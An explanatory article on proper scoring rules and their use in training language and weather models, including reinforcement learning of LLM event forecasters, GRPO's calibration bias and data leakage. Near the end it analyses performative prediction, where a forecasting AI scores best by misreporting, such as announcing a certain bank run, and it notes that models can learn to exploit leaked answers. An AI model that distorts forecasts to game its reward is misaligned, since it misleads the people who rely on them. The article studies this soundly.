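Here y is the outcome, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast F. The score is a loss that grows with the average distance between the draws and the outcome, and the subtracted term lowers it when the draws are more spread out. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, show that the score equals the Brier score for the question "will the value exceed z?", integrated over every threshold z. This makes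 it strictly proper, because the probabilities for all thresholds together determine the whole distribution.

Suppose a storm will either miss a valley or drop 4 cm of rain on it, with equal probability. An honest forecast puts half its probability on 0 and half on 4. Either way, its draws lie 2 cm from the outcome on average and 2 cm from each other. Its CRPS is the first distance minus half the second, or 2 − 1 = 1. A forecast of exactly 2 cm is also 2 cm from the outcome but has no spread, so its CRPS is 2.

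Squared error rewards predicting the mean, so a model trained on it would learn to predict 2 cm, an amount that never falls.

The energy score extends the CRPS to several numbers at once, such as a whole map, by replacing the absolute difference with the distance between two lists of numbers:

$$\text{ES}(F, y) = \mathbb{E}\|X - y\|^{\alpha} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|X - X'\|^{\alpha}.$$

The energy score is strictly proper for any exponent α between 0 and 2. At α = 2 it becomes the squared error of the forecast's mean, which is proper but not strictly proper because it depends only on the mean.

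The example can be extended to two neighbouring valleys, with the storm hitting both or neither. The table compares the true forecast with one that gives each valley an independent 50% chance of being hit, and with one that predicts 2 cm in both. The variogram score in the last row compares the expected difference in rainfall between the valleys with the actual difference and squares the error. All the scores are losses.

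| Expected score | Both or neither (true) | Each valley independently | 2 cm in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, average of the two valleys | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Energy score with α = 1 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 2.83 |
| CRPS of the total rainfall | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Squared error of the mean | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Variogram score | 0 | 4 | 0 |

### A language model trained with an energy score

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the energy score to train CALM, a language model that writes four tokens at a time. A separate network compresses four tokens into a list of 128 numbers and can recover the tokens from it with over 99.9% accuracy. CALM predicts the next list instead of the next token. There are infinitely many possible lists, so CALM can't compute a probability for each. Instead, a small network at its output turns random noise into a sample of the next list.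 In training, CALM draws eight samples at each step, and the loss falls as they get closer to the true list and further from each other.

CALM doesn't provide probabilities, so the researchers couldn't use cross-entropy to compare it with ordinary models. They used the Brier score instead. Its sum of squared probabilities is the chance that two independent samples from the model are identical, so two samples are enough for an unbiased estimate of the score. The estimate adds one point for each sample that matches the true text and subtracts one point if the samples match each other. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the model that samples from the true probabilities averages 0.38 + 0.38 − 0.38 = 0.38. The model that always answers A averages 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.

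Matches are very rare for long texts, so the BrierLM measure combines scores for runs of one to four tokens. On ordinary language models, its correlation with cross-entropy was −0.97.

A CALM model with 371 million parameters got a BrierLM of 5.72, slightly below the 6.05 of an ordinary model with 281 million, but used 44% less computation for training and 34% less for generating each token. The largest CALM scored 8.53 against 8.98 for the largest ordinary model, with 13% less computation for training and 37% less for generation. When CALM handled one token at a time, it performed worse than an ordinary model and used more computation. The savings come from handling several tokens at once, and these results are not evidence that training with the energy score works better than training with the log score.

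The experiments also tested the effect of strict propriety. In a small version of CALM, BrierLM was 4.70 with α = 1 and fell to zero with α = 2, where the score depends only on the predicted mean. The average of several sensible lists of numbers may not correspond to any sensible text.

CALM can't compute the log probability of its outputs. This is a drawback for later training stages, because the policy gradient raises the log probability of outputs with good rewards. Shao and colleagues leave adapting reinforcement learning to such models as an open problem.

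### Weather forecasts that don't blur

Weather forecasters have long run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together show the range of likely weather. Early machine-learned models instead produced a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error. Squared error penalises a sharp forecast twice for putting a storm slightly in the wrong place, once where the storm occurred and once where it was forecast, while a smooth map avoids this double penalty.

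AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), was such a model, and its maps lost fine detail the further ahead it forecast. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) trained a version with a CRPS loss that adds random noise inside the network, so each run gives a different forecast. Its individual forecasts kept realistic detail throughout the 15-day forecast period.

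They compared 50 of these forecasts with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble from February to September 2024. AIFS-CRPS improved the scores by 5–20% for most variables above the surface, although its grid was about three times coarser. It was worse high in the atmosphere, where the loss gave errors little weight. Its rainfall forecasts were better for about the first eight days and worse after that. Some of its ensembles were too spread out, which the researchers attribute to starting conditions designed for the physics-based system.

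Google DeepMind's FGN also trains on the CRPS. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) compared it with GenCast, the company's previous model, on weather from 2023. FGN had a better CRPS for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, by 6.5% on average, and its ensemble mean had 5.8% less error. Its predicted tracks for tropical cyclones three to five and a half days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's with one day less lead time. It produced forecasts eight times faster.

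FGN might be expected to beat GenCast on the score FGN was trained on, so the cyclone tracks are stronger evidence. Because the FGN and AIFS-CRPS papers use different baselines and periods, their percentages can't show which model is better.

Both teams sometimes trained with only two forecasts per example. The usual sample formula for the CRPS favours too little spread in such small ensembles because it also compares each forecast with itself. A "fair" version compares only different forecasts and is right on average. But with two forecasts, its loss is zero whenever one is perfect, however wrong the other is. If 4 cm of rain falls and the forecasts are 4 cm and 60 cm, their average error is 28 cm, and subtracting half their difference, also 28 cm, gives a loss of zero. Lang and colleagues therefore used a mixture of 95% fair CRPS and 5% ordinary CRPS.

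### What scoring each place separately guarantees

FGN's loss is an average of CRPS values for individual places and variables. At best, this guarantees the right distribution at each place, but not the right combinations. In the example with two valleys, the independent forecast has a perfect CRPS in each valley. But if a flood requires heavy rain in both, the forecast probability of a flood is 25% instead of 50%. Alet and colleagues make the same point using the example of a separate model for each location.

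Next-token training doesn't have this problem, even though it also adds up many small scores. Each token's prediction is conditional on the tokens before it, so the total score reflects how well the model predicts the dependence between tokens. A forecaster could do the same by predicting rain in one valley, then predicting rain in the other given what happened in the first. FGN instead predicts the whole map at once.

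Even so, FGN captured much of the joint structure. When Alet and colleagues averaged the forecasts over regions of 120 to 3,828 km before scoring them, FGN beat GenCast by 8.7% on average. It was also 4.8% better at wind speed, which depends on two separately predicted components. This is surprising because GenCast trains explicitly on the joint distribution.

They speculate that the explanation lies in where the randomness enters. A single list of 32 random numbers controls all 87 million values in FGN's output. The network can't easily vary each place independently, so the easiest way to get every local distribution right may be to vary the weather as a whole. FGN's final training stages may also have taught some joint structure indirectly, because they fed its forecasts back in as input for several steps, and a later forecast at one place depends on the earlier weather around it. But a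 smaller version without those stages still outperformed GenCast on almost every measure.

AIFS-CRPS adds separate noise at every point of its internal grid and also produces realistic maps, so the 32 numbers probably don't fully explain why FGN's maps are realistic. FGN's architecture may impose too much structure, since some of its humidity maps contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the network's internal mesh.

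The energy score rewards the right combinations directly, but Pic and colleagues report that it responds more to errors in the mean than to errors in dependence, and that it distinguishes forecasts less well as the number of dimensions grows. They recommend applying simple proper scores to several important quantities, such as regional totals or differences between places. In the table, the CRPS of the total detects the independent forecast. The variogram score detects it more clearly but gives a perfect mark to a forecast of 2 cm everywhere, so no single score of this kind is enough.

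### Denoising in diffusion models

GenCast is a diffusion model, as are many image generators. To train one, developers add random noise to a real map or image and adjust the network to recover the original with the smallest squared error. The prediction that minimizes this error is the average of all the originals that could have produced the noisy version. That average can be blurry, but the model avoids blurry output by removing a little noise at a time and predicting again after each step. If a valley is equally likely to get 0 or 4 cm of rain, the model predicts about 2 cm while the noise is heavy. As the noise shrinks, the prediction moves towards 0 or 4 cm.

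The best denoiser also contains information about the whole distribution. For Gaussian noise, the difference between its prediction and the noisy image, divided by the variance of the noise, is the gradient of the log density of noisy images, or the direction in which their probability rises fastest. A proper rule called the Hyvärinen score grades forecasts by this gradient:

$$\text{HS}(F, y) = 2\,\Delta \log f(y) + \|\nabla \log f(y)\|^2.$$

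Here f is the forecast density, ∇ is the gradient and Δ is the sum of second derivatives. The expected loss exceeds its minimum by the average squared error in the gradient, and denoising minimises the same error at each noise level. Squared error is improper for grading the realism of a single restored image, but training with it over all noise levels fits a full distribution. Each predicted value is also conditional on the entire noisy map, so the training covers the dependence between places.

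### A good likelihood doesn't guarantee good samples

A strictly proper score ranks the true distribution best, but it doesn't measure how good the samples from a slightly imperfect model will look. Suppose a language model produces excellent texts 1% of the time and random characters the other 99%. It gives every real text at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model alone would give, so its loss on a text is at most ln 100, or about 4.6, higher. For a text of 1,000 tokens with a loss of 2 per token, that is an increase of about 0.2%, even though 99 out of 100 samples are worthless. Conversely, a program that only repeats its training texts produces natural samples, but its loss on any new text is infinite.

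In *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, Huszár (2015) agrees with Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) that the training objective should reflect what the model is for. He considers maximum likelihood the wrong choice if the aim is natural-looking samples. He assumes that people judge a sample by how surprising it would be among real examples. Always producing the most probable example would minimize surprise, so he adds a reward for variety. The resulting objective is the KL divergence with the model first and the data second, the reverse of the order in cross-entropy training.

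The two orders give different results only when the model is imperfect. Suppose the storm's rainfall is always close to 0 or 4 cm, but the model can only produce a bell curve. Cross-entropy training matches the mean and the variance, giving a curve centred on 2 cm with a standard deviation of about 2 cm. About 38% of its samples fall between 1 and 3 cm, amounts that never occur, and 16% are negative. The reverse order favours a narrow curve at 0 or at 4 cm, whose samples are all realistic but leave out one of the two likely outcomes.

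Huszár's preferred divergence is hard to use because it requires the true probability of the model's output. He suggested approximating it with adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish the model's samples from real data. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty uses a divergence in the same direction, but avoids this problem because the reference model can compute a probability for any text.

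Developers can also adjust the samples after training. A sampling temperature T below 1 raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At T = 0.5, the probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for answers A, B and C become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and a sampled answer is right 42% of the time instead of 38%. The lower temperature reduces variety and worsens calibration, but the original probabilities remain in the model for tasks that need them.

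### Why scheduled sampling is improper

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of a real text, but when it generates text, it predicts from its own earlier output, which may include mistakes. The recurrent networks of 2015 often failed to recover after generating an unlikely word and went on to produce nonsense. To address this, Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, which replaces some of the earlier tokens with the model's own samples, more and more often as training goes on, while still scoring each prediction against the next token of the real text.

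Huszár showed that this objective is improper. If half of all texts are "heavy rain" and the other half "bright sun", the model may sample "bright" as the first word when the real text is "heavy rain". The loss then still rewards it for predicting "rain" next. The sampled word is independent of the real text, so whenever it replaces the real first word, the best prediction is 50% "rain" and 50% "sun".

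If replacements happen half the time, the best prediction after "bright" is 75% "sun" and 25% "rain". A perfectly trained model would write "bright rain" or "heavy sun" in a quarter of its texts, though neither occurs in the data. If every first word in training came from the model, half its texts would be wrong. A model with the true probabilities would get an infinite loss, because it gives no probability to "rain" after "bright". In general, the objective trains the model to ignore the preceding words and learn only which words are common at each position.

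Scheduled sampling nevertheless contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition. Huszár guesses that training stopped well before the optimum, at a point that happened to give a better model than ordinary training. *Professor Forcing* (2016) accepts his criticism but notes improvements on some tasks, and proposes adversarial training for the same problem. An improper objective can help at first, but more data and computation may then make the model worse.

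### Imitating the errors in the data

Even a perfect match to the data would not make a model truthful. Suppose that, after the words "The capital of Australia is", 90% of the texts in the training data continue with "Canberra" and 10% with "Sydney". The lowest possible average cross-entropy loss is 0.33, for a model that gives the two cities 90% and 10%. This model is perfectly calibrated to the texts, and it writes "Sydney" one time in ten. A model that gives Canberra 99% is closer to the truth about Australia, but its loss is higher, at 0.47, because it is further from the texts.

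Context can reduce this problem without removing it. If "Sydney" appears mainly in careless posts, a model can learn to give it a low probability after an encyclopaedia article, but it will also learn to give it a higher probability after a careless post. (Pretrained models also make errors that their data don't contain, including hallucinations, or invented facts.)

Weather models also learn from records that contain errors. FGN and AIFS-CRPS train on analyses, which are estimates of past weather that combine observations with a physics-based model. A strictly proper score rewards them for reproducing any bias in those estimates. Alet and colleagues left rainfall out of their main results because they didn't trust the data they would have used to score it.

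## Training language models to forecast events

Pretraining matches a model's probabilities to what people write, but people don't write about future events in proportion to how often they happen. Developers who want a model to forecast events can score its forecasts against actual outcomes.

### The training loop

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version. The researchers collected 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, where people bet on events, and picked a random date for each between its opening and scheduled close. The model receives the question and news headlines from before that date, writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. The researchers already know the outcome, so they can score the forecast immediately instead of waiting months.

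The reward is the negative Brier score, though other teams use the log score. An answer without a readable probability gets the worst possible reward, −1. The model writes several forecasts for each question, and a policy-gradient update makes the better-scoring ones more likely, along with the reasoning that led to them.

The model trains on each question once, in date order. Turtel and colleagues report that repeated passes cause severe overfitting because the model starts to memorize the outcomes. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, since a model that remembers an outcome scores best by forecasting 0 or 1.

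### One noisy outcome per question

A single outcome can favour the wrong forecast. Suppose a bill has a 70% chance of passing and the model writes two forecasts, 70% and 90%. If the bill passes, their Brier losses are 0.09 and 0.01. If it fails, they are 0.49 and 0.81. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, the 70% forecast has the lower expected loss, by 0.04. But there is a 70% chance that the bill passes and the update favours the 90% forecast.

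Averaging over many questions solves the problem, but slowly. The honest forecast's advantage varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.18, so it takes about 84 similar questions for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error. Distinguishing a 70% forecast from an 80% forecast takes about 336, because halving the gap between the forecasts quadruples the number of questions needed. Making more forecasts of the same question doesn't help, since they are all scored against the same outcome.

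Real questions are also rarely alike. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of US presidential elections, which come once every four years. A model has to generalise from elections held elsewhere in different circumstances.

Outcomes still carry enough information to learn from. In an earlier paper, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), three of Turtel's team fine-tuned two 14-billion-parameter models on real outcomes and, as a control, trained copies of both on randomised outcomes. On 2,300 test questions, the models trained on real outcomes had Brier scores of 0.197 and 0.200, significantly better than both the originals and the controls.

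### How an algorithm can undo a proper reward

A proper reward guarantees honest forecasts only if the training algorithm maximises its average. GRPO doesn't quite do this, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that this division makes forecasts overconfident.

Their first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true frequency of "yes". A minimal model chose a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category, and its reward was the log score. Trained with GRPO, it assigned 0.99 to every category with a true frequency above one half and 0.01 to every category below. It was well calibrated when trained with GRPO without the division, with PPO, or with RLOO, which uses the average reward of the other samples as its baseline.

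They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity in cells, and got similar results.

| Algorithm | ECE, artificial questions | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
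| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy ignores how confident a forecast is, so a developer who tracked nothing else would miss the fault.

A group of four forecasts can show how the bias arises. Suppose the true probability is 70% and the forecasts are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The first two columns of figures give each forecast's log score minus the group mean. The last two give averages over the outcomes, weighted 0.7 and 0.3.

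| Forecast | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average, without division | Average, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.21 | +0.59 | +0.03 | −0.64 |
| 70% | −0.06 | +0.30 | **+0.05** | −0.09 |
| 80% | +0.08 | −0.10 | +0.02 | +0.29 |
| 90% | +0.19 | −0.79 | −0.10 | **+0.44** |

Without the division, the honest forecast has the highest average advantage. But because all four forecasts were above 50%, the rewards vary much less when the event happens (a standard deviation of 0.15) than when it doesn't (0.52). Dividing by these standard deviations multiplies the small gains when the event happens by 6.6 and the large penalties when it doesn't by only 1.9, so the 90% forecast now has the highest average advantage.

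The effect is the same as if the event's true probability were 89%. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the general formula for large groups. GRPO in effect divides the probability of each outcome by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, then rescales the results to sum to one.

The bias also feeds on itself. If the forecasts cluster tightly around q, the two standard deviations are in the ratio q to 1 − q, and this holds for any smooth, strictly proper rule. The target that the update aims at is then

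$$\text{target odds} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If the true probability p is 0.7 and the model already forecasts 0.7, the target is 0.84. Once the model reaches 0.84, the target becomes 0.93, and it keeps rising until the model forecasts 1. Replacing the log score with the Brier score therefore doesn't help. The problem arises because the divisor depends on the outcome; dividing by a constant would be harmless. A skill score for a single rain forecast is improper for the same reason.

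Ye and colleagues tested this on real events with GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters. Whether the reward was the Brier score or the log score, the division made both scores steadily worse during training and left accuracy about the same. It made forecasts too extreme in these runs, though with three or more outcomes it can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

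Turtel and colleagues saw the same drift. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without the division. One forecast put the probability that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference at exactly zero, although this was unlikely rather than impossible.

Removing the division is the direct remedy, but it gives unusually large rewards more influence on updates. The Brier score limits this effect because it is bounded. The log score is unbounded, so developers usually cap it, though Ye and colleagues note that their capped version is no longer exactly proper. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for Chinese text and gibberish after both appeared in some outputs from their modified version. Lee and colleagues also suggest stopping training early, before forecasts cluster at 0 and 1.

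### Market prices as labels

Another way to deal with noisy outcomes is to score forecasts against a market price. A single outcome, used as an estimate of a 70% probability, has an average squared error of 0.21. A price that is wrong by ten percentage points has a squared error of 0.01, and matching that would require averaging 21 outcomes of the same kind. Lee and colleagues therefore favour prices for questions with few parallels and outcomes for questions with many.

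*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) compared training on probabilities with training on outcomes. It took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage probability. One version of a small model was scored against that probability, and another against the result of a coin toss weighted by it. After 512 examples, the first version gave the original answer about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A third version, rewarded only for correct formatting, did so 67.5% of the time, so training on the coin tosses slightly reduced accuracy.

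These runs used GRPO with the division, which would have led the model away from the true probabilities even with unlimited data. Levy acknowledged in a note added in October 2026 that this weakens the results for outcome-based training. In another of Levy's experiments, models trained on real outcomes ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy attributes this to noise, and the division seems an unlikely cause, since it pushes forecasts towards 0 and 1.

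Training on market prices went better. Levy used the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading and gave the models short news summaries. Training reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model's cross-entropy against market prices from 1.66 to 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But this measures agreement with the market, which only the small model was trained to imitate, so it doesn't show which model predicts events better.

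A model trained only on prices also cannot learn where the market is wrong. Lee and colleagues describe a compromise by Halawi and colleagues, who accepted any forecast between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% counted as correct.

### A small model against o1 and the market

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on outcomes alone. They got their best results by adding 100,000 automatically generated questions to the 10,000 from Polymarket. Their preferred algorithm was ReMax, which subtracts a baseline and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They tested the models on 1,265 later Polymarket questions.

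| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The ReMax model's lead over o1, a much larger reasoning model, is barely statistically significant. Combining seven forecasts probably contributed to it. The other trained model's lead isn't significant. The improvement in calibration is larger. All the models did much worse than the market.

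The researchers also simulated trading on the models' forecasts. For each question, they bought one share of "yes" if the model's probability was above the market price and one share of "no" if it was below, paying an extra cent for fees. A winning share paid $1. Trading on the ReMax model's forecasts made $52 on $433 spent, a return of 12%, while trading on o1's made $39.

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still make money from it, because a bet only has to be on the right side of the price. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, the market price implies 50% and the model predicts 90%. The model's expected Brier score is 0.33, worse than the market's 0.25, yet buying "yes" at 51 cents earns 9 cents on average. Most of the ReMax model's profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where it won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. On questions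 where the market was confident, the model did no better than chance.

Even if every price were exactly right, luck would move the total on 1,265 independent bets by about $14 in either direction. A profit of $52 is hard to explain by luck, unless many of the questions depended on the same events. The $13 lead over o1 could easily be luck. The untrained model also made a profit, possibly because some of the last quoted prices were out of date and nobody could have traded at them.

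### Learning to search

In these experiments the model was given its news, so training could improve only how it used the evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) made search part of training. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with GRPO and a Brier reward on 2,113 Polymarket questions, without showing it market prices. The model could search the web up to three times, read pages and fetch economic data before it submitted a probability.

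On 265 test questions, it had a soft-Brier score of 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 with the same tools. This score counts a missing forecast as 0.25. The paper presents the result as beating every frontier model tested, but the gap between the two models is far too small to distinguish from chance. If their forecasts typically differed by only ten percentage points, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.006, three times the gap. Detecting a real difference of 0.002 would take roughly 10,000 questions. The leads of 0.019 to 0.032 over three other models are more likely to be real.

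In absolute terms, both models scored worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50% to every question. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those priced between 10% and 90%, but the market prices still scored 0.189. Showing the models the market price improved their scores by 0.04 to 0.075, several times the largest effect of training.

Training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and raised the share of questions on which it submitted a forecast from 79% to almost 100%. Search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. Afifi and colleagues interpret this drop as discipline, since the trained model repeats fewer failed searches. Another possible explanation is that searching did little to raise the reward.

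Ye and colleagues more cleanly separated finding evidence from turning it into probabilities. They trained GLM-4.5-Air to search a dated news archive, then had four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, forecast from the articles that the original and trained versions found. All four forecast better from the trained version's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016 on the Brier score. When the original and trained versions forecast from the same articles, the trained version scored better by about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities, and a smaller part from finding better evidence.

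They also had the model forecast each event on several dates, which gave 3,965 forecasting tasks from 1,028 events. The same outcome grades every forecast of an event, so the extra dates add less information than the same number of separate events would, but they still helped. The original model had a Brier score of 0.731. Training on one date per event lowered it to 0.668, and training on several dates lowered it to 0.626, with the largest gain over single-date training on forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome. These scores add up the errors over all outcomes, so they run higher than the yes/no scores above. The crowd still did better than the trained model, and on a typical question it gave the actual outcome about 1.5 times the probability that the model did.

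### Leaked answers

Training on past events works only if the model has no access to the outcomes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feature leakage, where the input contains information from after the forecast date, from parametric leakage, where the model saw the outcome during pretraining. Either can inflate test scores. In training, a proper scoring rule also rewards the model for using leaked answers, so it learns to look for them instead of weighing evidence.

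Using only events later than the model's training data prevents parametric leakage, but it leaves few questions for the newest models. Researchers can generate more questions from recent news. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, a model of 8 billion parameters trained on such questions matched the much larger GPT-OSS 120B.

Feature leakage is harder to prevent because web pages change and search engines get dates wrong. Afifi and colleagues block prediction-market sites, remove anything dated after the cutoff, and use another language model to check what remains. Ye and colleagues search a fixed archive instead of the live web. Turtel and colleagues use OpenAI's o3 to flag test questions whose headlines reveal too much, and drop those questions.

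The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose researchers assemble a dataset of resolved questions in June and include "Will the minister resign before December?" That question could have resolved by June only if she had resigned, so a model could learn to answer "yes" to every question of this form. Turtel and colleagues kept only test questions whose original closing date had already passed.

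Strict filters can leave a model with only old information. In one run that Afifi and colleagues published, the model had to forecast in June 2026 whether Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected both pages that the model tried to open. The model then based its argument on the US withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018 and the 2024 election campaign.

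### Reasoning that argues for one outcome

The model in that run put the chance of a meeting at 20%. There was no meeting, so its Brier score was 0.04, an excellent result for a forecast based on almost no current evidence. On a yes/no question, a forecast that leans the right way scores well whatever the reasons behind it. The update then reinforces the whole text, including any one-sided argument. Over many questions, bad reasoning should lose more reward than it gains, but with noisy outcomes that may take a long time. Bereket and Leskovec likewise caution that their calibrated forecasts don't necessarily reflect rigorous reasoning about uncertainty.

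Lee and colleagues propose extra rewards for consistent reasoning and for correct answers to related subquestions. For example, a model that predicts the outcome of a trial might also have to predict which witnesses will appear. A model is less likely to pass several such tests by luck. Consistency is also easy to check without waiting for outcomes. For example, the probabilities that a candidate drops out by April, drops out later or never drops out must sum to one. Afifi and colleagues took a simpler approach and told their model to list evidence for and against with every search.

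An extra reward can distort a model's forecasts. Ye and colleagues use one that only checks the format, and they prove that it leaves the optimum unchanged as long as the best forecaster can satisfy every check. A reward for persuasive explanations might not meet that condition, because a confident argument for one outcome can be more persuasive than an honest explanation of a 60% forecast.

### Human forecasters and markets

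AI forecasters improved quickly in 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench questions. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

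Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) points out that parity here means the difference was too small to detect. Its author, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, also considers tournament wins closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still thought AI worse than top human forecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

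There is less evidence on how models perform against markets. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a US prediction market. Unlike Turtel's simulation, this used real money, but it is only one portfolio over a few months.

Most of the winning systems probably weren't trained on outcomes, so their success doesn't show that such training works. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic writes that the best tournament method so far had combined an off-the-shelf model with specialised software for gathering information. Mantic then also trained a model on about 10,000 questions. According to Afifi and colleagues' summary of the results, training raised the open model gpt-oss-120b's Metaculus baseline score by 7 points when it had research to read and 3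 points when it didn't, and the model finished marginally above Gemini 3 Pro.

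## Forecasts that change the outcome, and questions that never resolve

The models in those experiments trained on questions that had already resolved, so their forecasts couldn't change the answers. But a forecast about an open question can change the outcome if people read it and act on it. A prediction of high inflation may lead shoppers to buy early and push prices up, and a prediction of certain victory may keep a candidate's supporters at home. Researchers call this performative prediction. Early work on scoring rules excluded it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes McCarthy's 1956 assumption that neither the forecaster nor her client can influence the event.

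Other questions never resolve, and developers then have to score forecasts against people's judgements. Proper scoring rules can go wrong in both situations.

### When a false forecast scores better

Suppose that publishing a forecast q makes the event's probability p = 0.3 + 0.5q. Only a forecast of 60%, called a fixed point, is still accurate once people have read it, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The table splits the expected Brier loss of four forecasts into p(1 − p), which measures how unpredictable the event is, and the penalty for misreporting.

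| Report q | Resulting probability p | p(1 − p) | (q − p)² | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | **0.20** |

The forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting 100%. That forecast makes the event more likely, but it is still 20 percentage points too high. Under the log score she would not report 100%, but her best report is still about 82%, which makes the probability 71%.

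Because the forecaster can now change p(1 − p), the penalty for a small lie is especially small relative to the gain. Moving the forecast from 60% to 62% lowers p(1 − p) by 0.0021 and adds a misreporting penalty of only 0.0001.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is the normal case. For every strictly proper rule, there are situations in which the only fixed point isn't the optimal report. If the forecast's influence varies smoothly and at random, an optimal report between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point. In simulations of 948 random cases with five outcomes and the Brier score, the straight-line distance between the optimal report and the true distribution averaged 0.10.

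There may also be several fixed points. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate if published, so the AI could honestly announce 10%, which would probably save the bank. Under their formula, however, the AI gets its best expected Brier score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the actual probability about 95%.

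### Can another scoring rule restore honesty?

The convex functions introduced earlier show what a better rule would need. Let f(q) be the probability that results from publishing q. The expected reward is G(q) + G′(q)(f(q) − q), and setting its derivative to zero gives the error of the best report, provided that report is not 0 or 1:

$$q - f(q) = f'(q)\,\frac{G'(q)}{G''(q)}.$$

The error is the strength of the forecast's influence, f′, multiplied by a ratio set by the scoring rule. For the Brier score this ratio is q − 0.5, so the error tends to be larger for confident forecasts. If G′ is the exponential function e^(Kq), the ratio is 1/K, and a large enough K makes the error as small as we like. Oesterheld and colleagues use such rules to prove that, for two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, a proper rule can keep the best report within any chosen distance of the truth.

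In the opening example, K = 50 makes 62% the best report, and the resulting probability is 61%. But with that K, the same small error is penalised about 4,000 times as heavily near two-thirds as near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. They warn that a model trained on such a rule might learn to predict well near two-thirds and badly near one-half. When there are several fixed points, the rule also favours the highest or the lowest.

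This remedy fails with three or more outcomes, where Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The possible forecasts for two outcomes lie on a line, so the stakes can rise steadily from one end to the other, but with three outcomes they fill a triangle. When a forecast has only a weak influence on the outcome, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence.

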